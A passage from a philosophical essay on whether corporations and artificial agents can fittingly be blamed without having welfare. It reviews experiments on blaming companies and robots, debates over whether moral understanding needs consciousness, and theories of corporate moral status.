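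This made twelve versions, and each person read one. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded those who failed an attention check or answered too fast, which left 513, or about 43 per version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally.

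The table shows the proportion of variation in four of these ratings that each factor explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors (partial eta squared).

| Rating | Who acted | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongness** | 0.1% | 18.9% | 1.8% |
| **Blame** | 3.8% | 21.9% | 0.2% |
| **Jarvis knew** | 0.9% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
| **Jarvis wanted to pollute** | 0.6% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

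Jarvis's knowledge mattered most. People judged the action wrong if Jarvis had foreseen the pollution and not wrong otherwise, whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the man in all four situations, although Stuart and Kneer had predicted that they would blame it less. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the man, except when it knew nothing and did no harm, where the difference was not statistically significant.

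People might have meant only that the company or the robot "knew" in a loose sense. To check, Stuart and Kneer showed them the story again with four descriptions: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. People speaking loosely should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the company and the robot, but participants showed no such preference.

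In the strangest result, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*, people blamed the robot less when its action did harm than when it didn't. Their favoured explanation is that when people have been hurt, we look for a responsible human being and so blame the robot less. This doesn't explain why people didn't also blame the company less when it did harm, since a company has human beings behind it too. The effect was also barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so it needed replication before anyone relied on it heavily. Few people had talked to a capable AI system when they answered these questions, so their answers about robots are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

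The result for companies is more useful here, but it has two limits. With about 43 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference between the company and the man. Stuart and Kneer also asked about knowledge and desire but not about feeling. The conclusion that people blame companies fully while thinking them less able to feel therefore combines answers from different groups of people in separate studies.

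### Are people blaming the executives they imagine?

People judged Jarvis Ltd. just as they judged Jarvis the man. We would expect this if people treat a company as an agent in its own right, but also if they read "Jarvis Ltd." and picture whoever runs it. The shared name probably encouraged them to picture a person, since the questions were all about "Jarvis". If people are picturing executives, the experiments show only that they blame human beings, who can feel.

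Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally understand statements about a group's mental states *distributively*, as statements about various members. If so, Knobe and Prinz's results show little about how people think of companies themselves.

Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, looked for cases where people would say something of a group but not of its members. They gave 116 Yale students and faculty eight short stories. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. People tended to agree that the association preferred classic rock but not that any of its members did. Across the four stories of this kind, whether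 the question was about the group or its members accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in answers. The stories resemble Pettit's example of a company that reaches a view none of its employees holds, and the answers show that people don't always use a group's name as shorthand for its members. But people may have taken "preferred" to mean only "chose", and the stories weren't about blame.

In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 19 people and found that the brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were about as active for companies as for individuals. They admit that people may still have been thinking of the companies' members to some degree. If people were picturing executives, the scans should have shown the same result.

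*Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) offers better evidence against the distributive reading. People saw more agency in tightly knit groups than in loose ones, but less agency in the individual members of the tightly knit groups. If a group's agency were just its members' agency, the two should rise together.

*The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) is the most direct test of blame. It builds on Knobe's earlier finding that people blame someone for a bad side effect more readily than they praise them for a good one. In the basic story, a company's board approves a profitable programme and says it doesn't care whether the environment is harmed or, in the other version, helped. Seventy-five people rated the board on a scale from 0 to 8. On average, they gave the board 7.23 for blame when the environment was harmed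 and 3.45 for praise when it was helped.

Michael and Szigeti then gave 411 people a version with three board members, Benson, Franklin and Sorel. Either all three supported the programme, or all three opposed it and tried to stop it but had to follow a decision procedure that took no account of their personal views. The members' opposition made no detectable difference to how much people blamed or praised the board. Across the harmful and helpful versions combined, the board's average rating was 6.19 when the members agreed and 6.22 when they objected, while the members' own average fell from 5.92 to 5.22. If people blamed a board only by blaming its members, the members' opposition should have reduced the board's blame too.

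This is strong evidence that people weren't simply adding up the blame that Benson, Franklin and Sorel deserved. But people still gave the objectors a good deal of blame, perhaps because they thought the objectors could have resigned. And a reader who excused all three members could still have been thinking of other people when blaming "the board", such as whoever wrote the procedure that bound the board, whoever proposed the programme, or the shareholders who profited from it.

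The story in Michael and Szigeti's last experiment mentioned only ACME Inc., its policies and its profits. Of the 101 people who read the harmful version, 91 per cent rated the company's blame above the midpoint of the scale. Michael and Szigeti think this helps to rule out the distributive reading, because people tend to see corporations as unified. But readers of a story with no people in it can still imagine people to blame. A better test would identify everyone who could be at fault, including whoever wrote the rules, give each of them a good excuse, and measure how much readers still blame the company. That would be Shoemaker's pure case, which none of these experiments quite tests.

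People's feelings about punishment seem to depend more on whether they can see a human being. In another of Tang and Gray's experiments, 200 people read that a firm had used child labour and that angry members of the public had threatened it with a crossed-out picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive. People were more satisfied with the punishment when the picture showed the chief executive (3.27 out of 7, against 2.79), and a larger, preregistered replication found the same effects. Tang and Gray attribute this to the chief executive making the company itself seem able to suffer. But they didn't specify whose suffering they were asking about, so people may just have been pleased that a person was frightened.

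Tang and Gray also varied how much the chief executive seemed to feel. When they described him as having a "rich inner life", people rated the company's own capacity for feeling at 5.91, compared with 3.15 when he was "an empty human shell". Yet satisfaction with the punishment rose only from 2.46 to 2.94. When a restaurant had given its customers food poisoning, people found its apology a little more sincere from the chief executive (4.80) than from a waitress (4.33) or with only the company's logo (4.24). These results give Shoemaker some support, since people do seem to want feeling from a company that has done wrong. But Tang and Gray didn't measure blame, and people can want remorse from a wrongdoer and still blame one that can't feel any.

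### What people blame and what deserves it

Even if better experiments confirmed that people blame companies themselves, without first deciding whether companies can feel, it wouldn't follow that the blame is fitting. Sepinwall and Shoemaker can accept every result above and still say that people are making a mistake.

Michael and Szigeti argue that individualists such as Velasquez can't claim common sense is on their side and need to explain why so many people go wrong about companies. Jenkins and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, though they don't mean to help the individualists. People may apply their ability to understand minds to anything with the right sort of abstract structure, whatever it is made of. The experiments can't settle whether doing so is a mistake. Velasquez could say that the habit works well for human beings but leads people to wrong conclusions about companies.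 Pettit could reply that anything with the right structure is an agent, so the habit is working properly.

Michael and Szigeti also appeal to Strawson, who held that a philosophical theory is suspect if it departs too far from our actual practice of blame. But that practice includes exemptions from blame, and the critics want to extend them to companies.

The results do count against arguments that rely on what people ordinarily think. Collins, for example, starts from the claim that we do not think complex machines blameworthy, and explains this by their lack of sentience. But Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot only somewhat less than the man. Collins could answer that they may have imagined a robot with feelings. Phelan provides some evidence for this in *The analytic functionalists were probably right*, reporting that people are quite willing to ascribe feelings to robots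 under certain descriptions. If the participants did so, they were blaming something they took to be sentient. Collins would then be wrong that we do not think complex machines blameworthy, but could still be right that we do not blame things we think lack sentience.

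## Moral understanding without experience

List and Pettit think that an agent is fit for blame only if it can judge whether its options are right or wrong. Many acts are wrong because they hurt someone, and a company has never felt pain. If only something that has felt pain can grasp why hurting people is wrong, companies lack a capacity that most accounts of blame require. Piovarchy, who would blame a psychopath with no grasp of morality, could accept that result, but List and Pettit could not. This objection is more basic than the one about remorse, because remorse comes after the wrong, and a company that can't grasp the demand not to hurt people may never have been subject to it.

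### The case for a consciousness requirement

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that take part in moral life as we do. They give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and they also insult, threaten and betray, but none of it brings them any pleasure, shame or guilt. Véliz accepts that such creatures could do a great deal of good and harm, as the weather can, but thinks they could not be moral agents. She draws the same conclusion about algorithms, the paper's main subject. If companies feel nothing, the reasoning applies to them too.

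Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because her foot hurts, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, which was her pain, because it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is in a similar position. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so the weight of the bags works as an instruction to the robot rather than a reason to help.

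Véliz thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like; we needn't have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her.

The other part of the argument is about caring. When we think of doing something, we imagine how it would affect people, and the thought moves us. We flinch at the idea of injuring someone and smile at the idea of making a friend happy. Véliz calls this an "internal moral lab". Following David Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. A thing without feelings might have a weighted list of values, but nothing on the list would matter to it.

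For companies, the point about caring is the greater threat. Purdue's crimes included lying to a regulator, and nobody needs to have felt pain to see that a regulator relies on truthful reports. Véliz says only that a zombie's response to reasons is questionable in some moral cases. But if valuing anything requires feeling, a company can't value honesty, however well it knows what honesty requires.

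Véliz also expects an unfeeling agent to make mistakes. Morality is not a set of rules that can be applied without judgement, so such an agent would have to follow some stand-in for it. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry. That rule usually works, but it would stop the machine from vaccinating a child. The programmer can add an exception, but the machine will go wrong again in a case that nobody foresaw.

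Véliz's evidence from human beings comes from psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is right and wrong, but lack guilt and sympathy. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, but this is no counterexample, because Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. Véliz adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Perhaps people who feel less pain find it harder to take other people's pain seriously.

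### Building a moral agent without feeling

Semler (2025) replies in detail, using Alison Hills's account of understanding against the consciousness requirement. The reply is in an Oxford doctoral thesis supervised by Hills and by Véliz herself.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could have the four capacities that moral agency seems to need: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. It would still need *access consciousness*, meaning that the contents of its mental states are available for use in memory and reasoning.

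On the standard theory, intentional action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. You can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack your passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Desires are the harder case because some of them plainly are felt, but a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Semler relies on a view, described by Pettit, that a desire is whatever works together with belief to produce action, whether or not anyone feels it. Philosophers call this view Humean too, so appealing to Hume doesn't settle whether an unfeeling thing can want something.

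The robot also needs moral concepts, and concepts such as pain that moral reasoning depends on. It can't know what pain feels like, but Semler points out that we too think about other people's pain from the outside. The robot could know that creatures in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. The philosopher Rodogno objects that nobody fully grasps the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. Rodogno compares someone without them to a blind woman with a device that detects the colour of everything she touches. She could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about colours, but would miss how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that she would still have the concept of red, could learn that blue calms people, and might even work out for herself why red makes them think of anger.

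On Semler's account, responding to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower path and injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters morally, count it against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. Feelings help people do all this, but they also get in the way, as when self-interest makes it hard to be fair. We sometimes make moral decisions coolly, without feeling the force of the reasons on either side. If we learned that someone had made a series of sensible decisions this way, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

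Véliz argues that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull, and wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. The second claim is out of date, because people now argue with AI systems every day and the systems often change what they are doing. If these systems feel nothing, then things without feelings can at least behave as though they respond to reasons, and Véliz has to explain what is missing when they do.

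Moral understanding takes more than responding correctly, because someone could do that by following a rulebook. Hills lists six abilities involved in understanding why something is so. Here they are, applied to the woman with the zombie on her foot.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| **Follow someone else's explanation** | She says why it is wrong to stand on her foot, and you see her point |
| **Explain it in your own words** | You tell a third person why it is wrong |
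| **Draw the conclusion from the reason** | You learn that it hurts her and conclude that it is wrong |
| **Do the same in a similar case** | You learn that a closing door will crush her fingers and conclude that it is wrong to push it |
| **Supply the reason for the conclusion** | You hear that it is wrong to stand there and explain that it hurts her |
| **Do the same in a similar case** | You hear that it is wrong to push the door and explain that it would crush her fingers |

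Semler thinks that none of these abilities requires feeling, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations. A critic could say that the zombie can't really explain the wrong in its own words. If we ask why it matters that her foot hurts, the zombie can say that people hate pain and will give up a lot to avoid it, but it knows this only from watching and listening to them, while we have felt pain ourselves. Yet most of us couldn't add much to the zombie's explanation, and would soon be insisting that pain is just bad. We seem to have better evidence than the zombie for the same claim. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether we also understand the claim better.

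Psychopaths have a lot of *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, but little *affective empathy*, which is feeling it with them. Some researchers think that autistic people show the opposite pattern. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola infers that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Semler suggests two other explanations of the evidence about psychopaths. They may understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them moral agents who act badly. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they govern their own behaviour poorly in many ways, not because they lack empathy. Since psychopaths differ from other people in all these respects at once, they are weak evidence for either side. They also have feelings of some kind, so they can't show what an agent without feelings would understand.

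Semler then turns to Véliz's minimum, the idea that some experience of pleasure and pain is enough to build moral understanding on. Mel, who has been sad, can't work out from her sadness what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent it if she tried. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters morally that another person is one. We also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though none of us can imagine how its suffering feels. Semler concludes that our own experience doesn't explain our understanding in these cases.

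But everybody in these examples has felt something, as Semler admits. The octopus example may even support Véliz, since we think it is wrong to hurt octopuses because we think they feel pain, and we may have got the idea of pain from our own. Semler calls the claim that an agent could understand morality without any experience "to some extent, speculative", because no such agent exists. The argument mainly leaves defenders of the consciousness requirement with more to explain. They have to say why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt some pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality.

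Semler's answer about caring is less successful. Semler rightly points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act morally only for their own pleasure, but Véliz doesn't need that idea, since sympathy can move me to help you without my helping in order to feel better. Semler does better with the suggestion that an unfeeling agent could simply want other people to be well off. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it wouldn't enjoy getting its own way. Véliz will say that this is a goal and that nothing matters to the agent that has it, which returns them to their disagreement about what a desire is.

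Semler lacks an example of an agent without consciousness, and companies would be a poor one because they are full of conscious people. Semler says only that companies may or may not be moral agents, and that if they aren't, the reason will not be that they lack consciousness.

### Kantian companies

A defender of corporate blame can also reject Véliz's Humean starting point. Kant held that moral demands come from reason and that we should meet them whatever we feel. Hess (2018) argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* that companies can be moral agents by Kant's standards without phenomenal consciousness. Hess considers three increasingly demanding accounts of those standards.

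On the least demanding account, a moral agent can act on principles it could accept for everyone and can treat humanity as an end in itself. It is easy to imagine a company doing both. A drug company might forbid false reports because reports would be worthless if every company lied, and refuse to supply clinics it knows are exploiting addicted patients.

A stricter account adds that the agent must give these principles to itself, treat its own "humanity" as an end, and act out of respect for the moral law. The company would then have to adopt its rule about reports by its own procedures, not just because a regulator insisted, and keep the rule even when lying would be profitable and nobody would find out. "Humanity" presumably means the capacity to set ends and reason about them, since a company isn't human in any other sense. Respect is harder to find in a company because Kant called it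 a feeling, though one that reason produces. A company can have only a functional equivalent, such as a settled practice of putting the moral law before profit.

On the most demanding account, an agent with excellent principles may still need empathy to notice that a joke has humiliated someone. Hess replies that, so far as empathy is necessary, a company can use the information and insights it has produced, even if the company itself is not conscious. This seems to describe companies correctly, but the empathy belongs to the people who work there.

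### Borrowed understanding

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that run care homes. In both, the night staff have started sedating residents with dementia to keep them quiet. At Alder, a new carer is upset to see a man struggling to stay awake during his daughter's visit, and she reports the sedation. The board accepts that the company has been treating residents cruelly and bans the practice.

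At Birch nobody notices anything wrong, because the staff consider the pills routine. But the company has a program that compares drug records with staffing levels. It detects that sedation goes up whenever a shift is short-staffed, so it withdraws the night staff's authority to give the drug and adds carers to the rota. It also files an alert, which nobody reads.

Both companies have stopped the cruelty, but Alder seems to have understood what was wrong with it, while Birch seems only to have detected it. Hills's list suggests testing this by looking at what each company does in a similar case. Suppose the night staff, no longer able to use the pills, start unplugging the residents' call bells. The carer at Alder will see at once that this is the same kind of wrong. Birch's program will miss it because it only counts pills. The program may also cut off the heavy sedation that a dying resident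 needs, much as Véliz's machine would refuse to vaccinate a child.

Birch fails the test because its program is too narrow, and a better program might pass. Suppose it detected the unplugged bells, made an exception for the dying resident, and could explain to a family why it is wrong to drug someone for the staff's convenience. Semler would then have every reason to say that Birch understood, but Véliz would still disagree.

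Alder's understanding depends on why the board stopped the sedation. Suppose it had done so only because a lawyer warned that families might sue. The carer would have understood the cruelty, but the company would have understood only a legal risk. A company therefore doesn't understand a wrong merely because an employee does. The board has to recognise the carer's reason as a moral one, and the company has to apply it afterwards, for example by checking the call bells once it has heard about the pills.

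A critic can still say that Alder is only passing on what the carer understood. LeBar (2019) notes that on Björnsson and Hess's own view, anyone who claims that a company is a full moral agent must show that the company itself, and not just its members, has the relevant capacities. Alder doesn't meet that requirement if the only moral understanding there is the carer's.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List considers a similar worry, that a company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do. List answers that what matters is whether the company itself can respond when we reason with it, however its organisation makes that possible. This fits Pettit's account of how groups come to hold judgements. Once Alder's board has recorded the carer's reason, that reason binds managers who never met her, even after she leaves.

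But those managers have feelings too. Whenever Alder has to decide whether a new practice is cruel, the decision is made by someone who knows what suffering is like. This makes employees unlike the neurons List and Pettit compare them to, because a neuron doesn't understand anything by itself.

There are two ways to defend corporate blame. One is to count the employees' experience towards the company's understanding, in which case Véliz's requirement doesn't rule out blaming companies. Semler points out that defenders of the requirement could argue this themselves, and say that consciousness is still necessary because it gives rise to group agency. But the company would then qualify for blame only because it contains beings that have welfare. The other way is to say that the company's own unfelt judgement is enough. That would show more generally that blame can be fitting where there is no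 feeling at all, but it depends on Semler being right.

### Agents with no people inside

Artificial agents are the obvious test of whether moral understanding requires experience, because they have no members whose experience they could draw on. List thinks companies and artificial agents raise the same questions, and describes companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

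List's main argument that companies are agents is that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals, as in models of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has the property. This argument doesn't depend on a company's members, and it also works for a machine if treating it as an agent is the only way to explain what it does.

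To be responsible, an agent must also meet conditions on moral judgement, information and control, much like those in List's work with Pettit. The conditions don't include consciousness. List thinks well-organised companies can meet them, with the help of bodies such as ethics committees, and sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't.

List describes two ways to give a machine moral judgement. Engineers can program moral rules into it, or they can train it on thousands of examples of moral decisions, as they train systems to read chest X-rays. Rules make it easier to check in advance how the machine will behave, but morality is extremely hard to write down. Training may come closer to human judgement, but makes the machine harder to check. It also partly answers Véliz's objection about stand-ins, since nobody has to think of every exception beforehand. However, the examples come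 from people who know what pain is like, so a trained machine may still get its moral judgement from people even though it has none inside it.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that we can't learn anything from companies about whether machines are morally responsible, because companies consist of agents and act through them, and machines do neither. If a racist programmer writes a program that approves mortgages and later realizes that racism is wrong, the program goes on discriminating. But if everyone in a racist company realized this, they would start getting rid of its racist policies, and the company would change too.

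The contrast between companies and machines is slightly overstated, because a bank with reformed employees could keep using a discriminatory lending formula for years if none of them knew how it worked. Birch's program would likewise keep counting pills whatever the staff came to believe. Still, unlike a machine, a company usually has someone inside it who could notice what it is doing.

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if companies have beliefs, intentions and feelings, they are not to blame for what they do. If the members who carried out an act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it could act only as they directed. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to someone who can't help committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered their brain.

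Bhargava and Velasquez think that even if no member is to blame, we still have to show that the company's intentions led to the act in the right way. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. Before he can, his toddler mistakes a loaded gun for a toy and shoots the rival. The boss wanted his rival dead, but he didn't murder him. They complain that existing theories describe only a "corporation in a vat", which has bad intentions but no established connection with anything that happens. Machines don't have these problems because they act by themselves, so Bhargava and Velasquez think that anyone who wants to hold machines responsible would do better to argue for it directly.

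The comparison with the neuroscientist is unconvincing. His victim had a will of his own, which the operation overrode. A company has no will until its members' contributions give it one, so its members can hardly have forced it to act against its will. List and Pettit's account of control also supplies the connection that Bhargava and Velasquez say is missing, because a company's decision makes it almost certain that some employee will carry it out, whereas the boss's plan did nothing to make his toddler fire the gun.

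That account also allows for excuses, which Bhargava and Velasquez say current theories can't explain. In one of their examples, a foreign government plants an agent inside BP who causes an oil spill. BP has an excuse if nothing in its decisions or policies made the spill more likely, whether or not anyone finds the agent.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. List agrees that companies consist of people, whereas people only create machines, and thinks this may make machines even more independent than companies. Bhargava and Velasquez agree that a machine wouldn't have the excuse that its members made it do wrong. But because they grant companies every capacity a company might need, they don't ask where companies get their moral understanding. If a company gets it from its members, then removing the members also removes both the company's excuse and its understanding.

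### What remains without the members

The first premise of the argument from corporations is that blame is fitting when something with certain capacities for judgement and control does wrong without excuse. The premise doesn't require the wrongdoer to have members, so it can apply to a machine without being changed. But someone who agrees with Véliz could accept it for companies, whose employees supply the necessary experience, and reject it for anything that has no people in it. Defending the premise for such things requires Semler's argument or one like Hess's. On the most demanding of Hess's Kantian accounts, a machine would also need help from people outside it. For example, it could ask someone whether a remark had hurt them.

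Even if corporations have no welfare, it doesn't follow that machines have none. Collins thinks that groups acquire something akin to sentience from their members. Machines have no members, so in that respect the question of their welfare is simpler. But it may be harder to be sure that a machine will never feel anything. List thinks that companies lack the dense internal feedback that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness in mammals, and are unlikely ever to have it, whereas some future computers might. A machine that could feel pain would no longer be an example of blame without welfare, though it would have the experience that Véliz thinks moral understanding requires.

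The remaining premise, that some corporations have the capacities for blame, doesn't carry over to machines. List and Pettit trace a company's moral judgements to proposals from its members, and a machine has no members. The discursive dilemma doesn't help either, since it arises only where members vote. Anyone who wants to blame a machine therefore has to show that it can make moral judgements, has the information it needs and controls what it does. List regards that as an empirical question about each system, and some of the evidence will have to come from how the system handles cases that nobody prepared it for.

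## Moral standing without welfare

Corporations can be an example of blame without welfare only if they have no welfare. Most defenders of corporate blame have assumed that companies have none and that we owe them nothing for their own sake. Critics once used the second assumption against these defenders, arguing that if companies were moral agents, we would have to respect them as persons, which hardly anyone is willing to do.

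### The argument from absurdity

*Zombies Incorporated* quotes a summary of this argument by Hess, who rejects it.

1. If companies are moral agents, they are also persons.
2. If they are persons, they are entitled to important rights and protections that we traditionally reserve for human beings.
3. That is absurd.

So companies are not moral agents.

In the 1980s several philosophers, including Donaldson and Manning, used arguments of this kind against French's claim that companies are moral persons. Hess replies by linking rights to vulnerability. A company can work for a reward, but it can't feel elated if it wins or humiliated if it loses, so it can be a moral agent with duties without being a person with rights.

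This reply works if rights exist only to protect people from bad experiences, but some rights seem to do more. A man whose business partner deceives him for forty years may die happy without finding out, but the partner has still wronged him. Hess could say that the man was still the kind of being that deception can hurt. But then his right is no longer based on anything he experiences.

*Zombies Incorporated* drops the word "person", since we may owe consideration to things that nobody calls persons, such as animals or perhaps the world's oldest tree. The repaired argument is that we owe an important kind of moral concern to standard agents, whose psychology is like ours. We don't owe companies that kind of concern, so they are not standard agents.

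Three comparisons between companies and people support the claim that we owe companies less. In politics, people may join any party they like, but if companies could do the same, someone could use them to inflate a party's membership. The second comparison is about welfare. Suppose a president has to settle a wage dispute in which the workers want a rise of 5 per cent and their employers want to invest the money instead. Both outcomes would satisfy the same amount of desire and have the same long-run effects on the economy, yet it seems obvious that the workers' desires matter more. The third is about punishment. A man who drives an extremely wasteful car and spreads falsehoods about the climate may deserve our anger, but it would be monstrous to kill or mutilate him. If a coal company did the same amount of damage, we could reasonably shut it down or split it up.

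According to *Zombies Incorporated*, these judgements are more certain than any theory of corporate minds. The philosopher G. E. Moore similarly argued that common sense is more likely to be true than an extravagant philosophical view.

The wage dispute is the best of the three cases because it holds much else equal. But it shows only that a company's desires count for less than a person's, and they might still count for something. The coal company is a weaker case. Silver points out that companies don't fear death, and that a company may readily agree to be bought and broken up for a high enough price. Closing a company may therefore not be much like killing someone. A fairer comparison would take away something the company does pursue. If a court confiscated all of a firm's patents for filing a form late, most people would think the penalty excessive, although they might be thinking of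 the staff and investors.

The repaired argument also has a weaker conclusion than the original, only that companies aren't standard agents. Defenders of corporate blame can accept this conclusion because it leaves open whether companies can be blamed.

John Hasnas has made a related argument about voting. He starts from the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government, and argues that if companies are the kind of agents Pettit describes, they should have the vote. This could be a reason to reject Pettit's view of companies or to enlarge the electorate. Hess's reply doesn't answer this argument because, as Silver notes, Hasnas thinks companies would have this right even if they were neither sentient nor conscious.

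The principle is open to doubt. Taken literally, it would also give votes to foreigners whose jobs depend on a country's tariffs. It is usually stated in terms of people's interests, and "interest" is ambiguous. Lovett and Riedener grant that Goldman Sachs has interests in the sense that a plant has an interest in good light, but they deny that such interests give anyone a moral claim. So Hasnas's argument depends partly on whether anything is good for a company in a sense that matters morally.

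### Can a company's life go well?

Theories of welfare disagree about what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, and they give different answers about companies.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Could a company have welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonism** | Pleasant experiences | No, if it feels nothing |
| **Desire theory, broad version** | Getting what one acts to bring about | Yes |
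| **Desire theory, narrow version** | Getting what one is disposed to feel good about | No, if it feels nothing |
| **Objective list theory** | Having certain goods, such as knowledge or friendship, whatever one's attitude to them | Only if some item on the list requires no feeling |
| **Perfectionism** | Developing the capacities central to one's nature | Only if things that aren't alive can have a nature of the right kind |

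Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that only things capable of *affect* can have welfare. Affect covers emotions, moods, and bodily sensations such as itches and pains. Hedonism plainly implies this view. Whether desire theories imply it depends on what a desire is. In one sense, I desire whatever I intentionally act to bring about, and companies have plenty of desires in that sense. In another, I desire something only if it would give me some positive feeling under the right conditions.

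Mogensen prefers the second sense for theories of welfare, partly because of an argument by Chris Heathwood. Suppose you give up a holiday to look after a difficult uncle purely from duty, and nothing about it appeals to you. You achieve your aim, but it would be natural to say that you sacrificed your own interests. That would be hard to explain if achieving any aim at all made your life go better. A company likewise pursues all its aims without finding any of them appealing.

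Objective lists are harder to rule out. Many of the usual items, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty, involve feeling. Achievement takes effort, and Mogensen thinks effort plausibly requires a capacity for negative feelings. Knowledge doesn't obviously require feeling, but Mogensen suggests that an unfeeling agent might still lack knowledge because it might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs. This argument won't work for companies, because Pettit describes groups as making all-or-nothing judgements. If knowledge is good for whoever has it, an oil company may be better off knowing where the oil is, even if it never drills. Few people would believe that, which is some reason to doubt that knowledge alone is good for something that cares about nothing.

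A more general reason for linking welfare to feeling is that something can't be good for you if it leaves you completely cold. Mogensen discusses Stan, a big-city lawyer who thinks moving to a small town near his family would be good for him, but is too burnt out to take any pleasure in the idea. Dale Dorsey concludes that someone can value a thing without feeling anything for it. Mogensen replies that Stan's exhaustion is hiding a feeling he would otherwise have. If Stan instead thrived on the noise of the city and became glum whenever he visited the small town, his belief that he would be better off there would seem mistaken.

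Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, object to using this idea against agents that have no feelings. They think it appeals to us because we don't want other people to tell us what is good for us, so it would be perverse to use it to overrule an agent that can say what its own good is. But Stan can also say what he thinks is good for him, and in Mogensen's version he is wrong. His own reaction to the town shows that he is wrong, so nobody else is imposing a view on him. A company has no such reactions. This probably means that its judgements about its own good aren't about welfare at all, though it could instead mean that they can never be mistaken.

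Silver offers a different argument that things can be good for a company. It responds to Michael Keeley, who thinks that people have goals for a company but the company has no goals of its own. Silver replies that an investment can be in a company's long-term interest even if, before it pays off, every shareholder sells, all the employees leave and new customers replace the old ones. This shows that what is good for a company can differ from what is good for the people involved with it today. But the comparison with an engine still applies, since regular servicing is good for an engine whoever owns it in twenty years.

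Silver also argues that companies must have ends if they act, because acting means doing something for a reason, and having a reason requires having an end. Defenders of corporate agency should accept this, but the example of the uncle shows that achieving an end isn't always good for whoever achieves it. They can therefore say that a company has ends and still deny that it has welfare, provided they also reject the broad version of the desire theory and any list of goods that includes one requiring no feeling. The third premise holds on most theories of welfare, but not all.

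### Silver's case for corporate patients

Silver argues that philosophers who believe in corporate agency should also think companies are moral patients, given what else they say about companies. The argument depends on those views and isn't meant to prove that companies are moral patients. Silver takes five proposed grounds of moral status and argues that companies, as these philosophers describe them, satisfy each one.

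The argument works best with the Kantian ground, autonomy, since philosophers who say that companies weigh reasons can hardly deny that companies have it.

The next ground is the ability to care. Agnieszka Jaworska ties full moral status to caring, because what we care about gives us a unified self. For Jaworska, caring about something typically involves joy when it does well, fear when it is in danger and grief when it is lost. Companies don't grieve, but Silver replies that judgements of value could unify a company the way emotions unify a person. A firm can, for example, hire people who share its values and choose investments that match them.

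Silver then looks for a corporate equivalent of pleasure and pain. A firm that can't get the resources it wants may lay off staff or rush into badly planned projects. One that wins an award as a good place to work may put the plaque in the lobby and buy everyone champagne. These equivalents are weak, because the employees enjoy the champagne rather than the firm, and a budget rule could produce the layoffs. Silver admits that it would be very difficult to identify a state that does everything pain does. A defender of corporate agency can also think that any state that functions as a belief is a belief, without thinking the same about pain.

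That leaves conscious experience. We can't observe other people's experiences, but we assume they have them because they are like us. Silver argues that companies are so unlike us that we might not notice if they were conscious. We shouldn't simply assume that they aren't, since we could be wronging a whole class of beings every day.

*Zombies Incorporated* answers that having to respect companies' autonomy and welfare would be risky too, because companies don't have a good record and could then do more harm to people and animals. It also treats the differences between companies and us as evidence that companies aren't conscious. The second point is better, because the danger matters for deciding what to do while we are unsure but has no bearing on whether companies feel anything.

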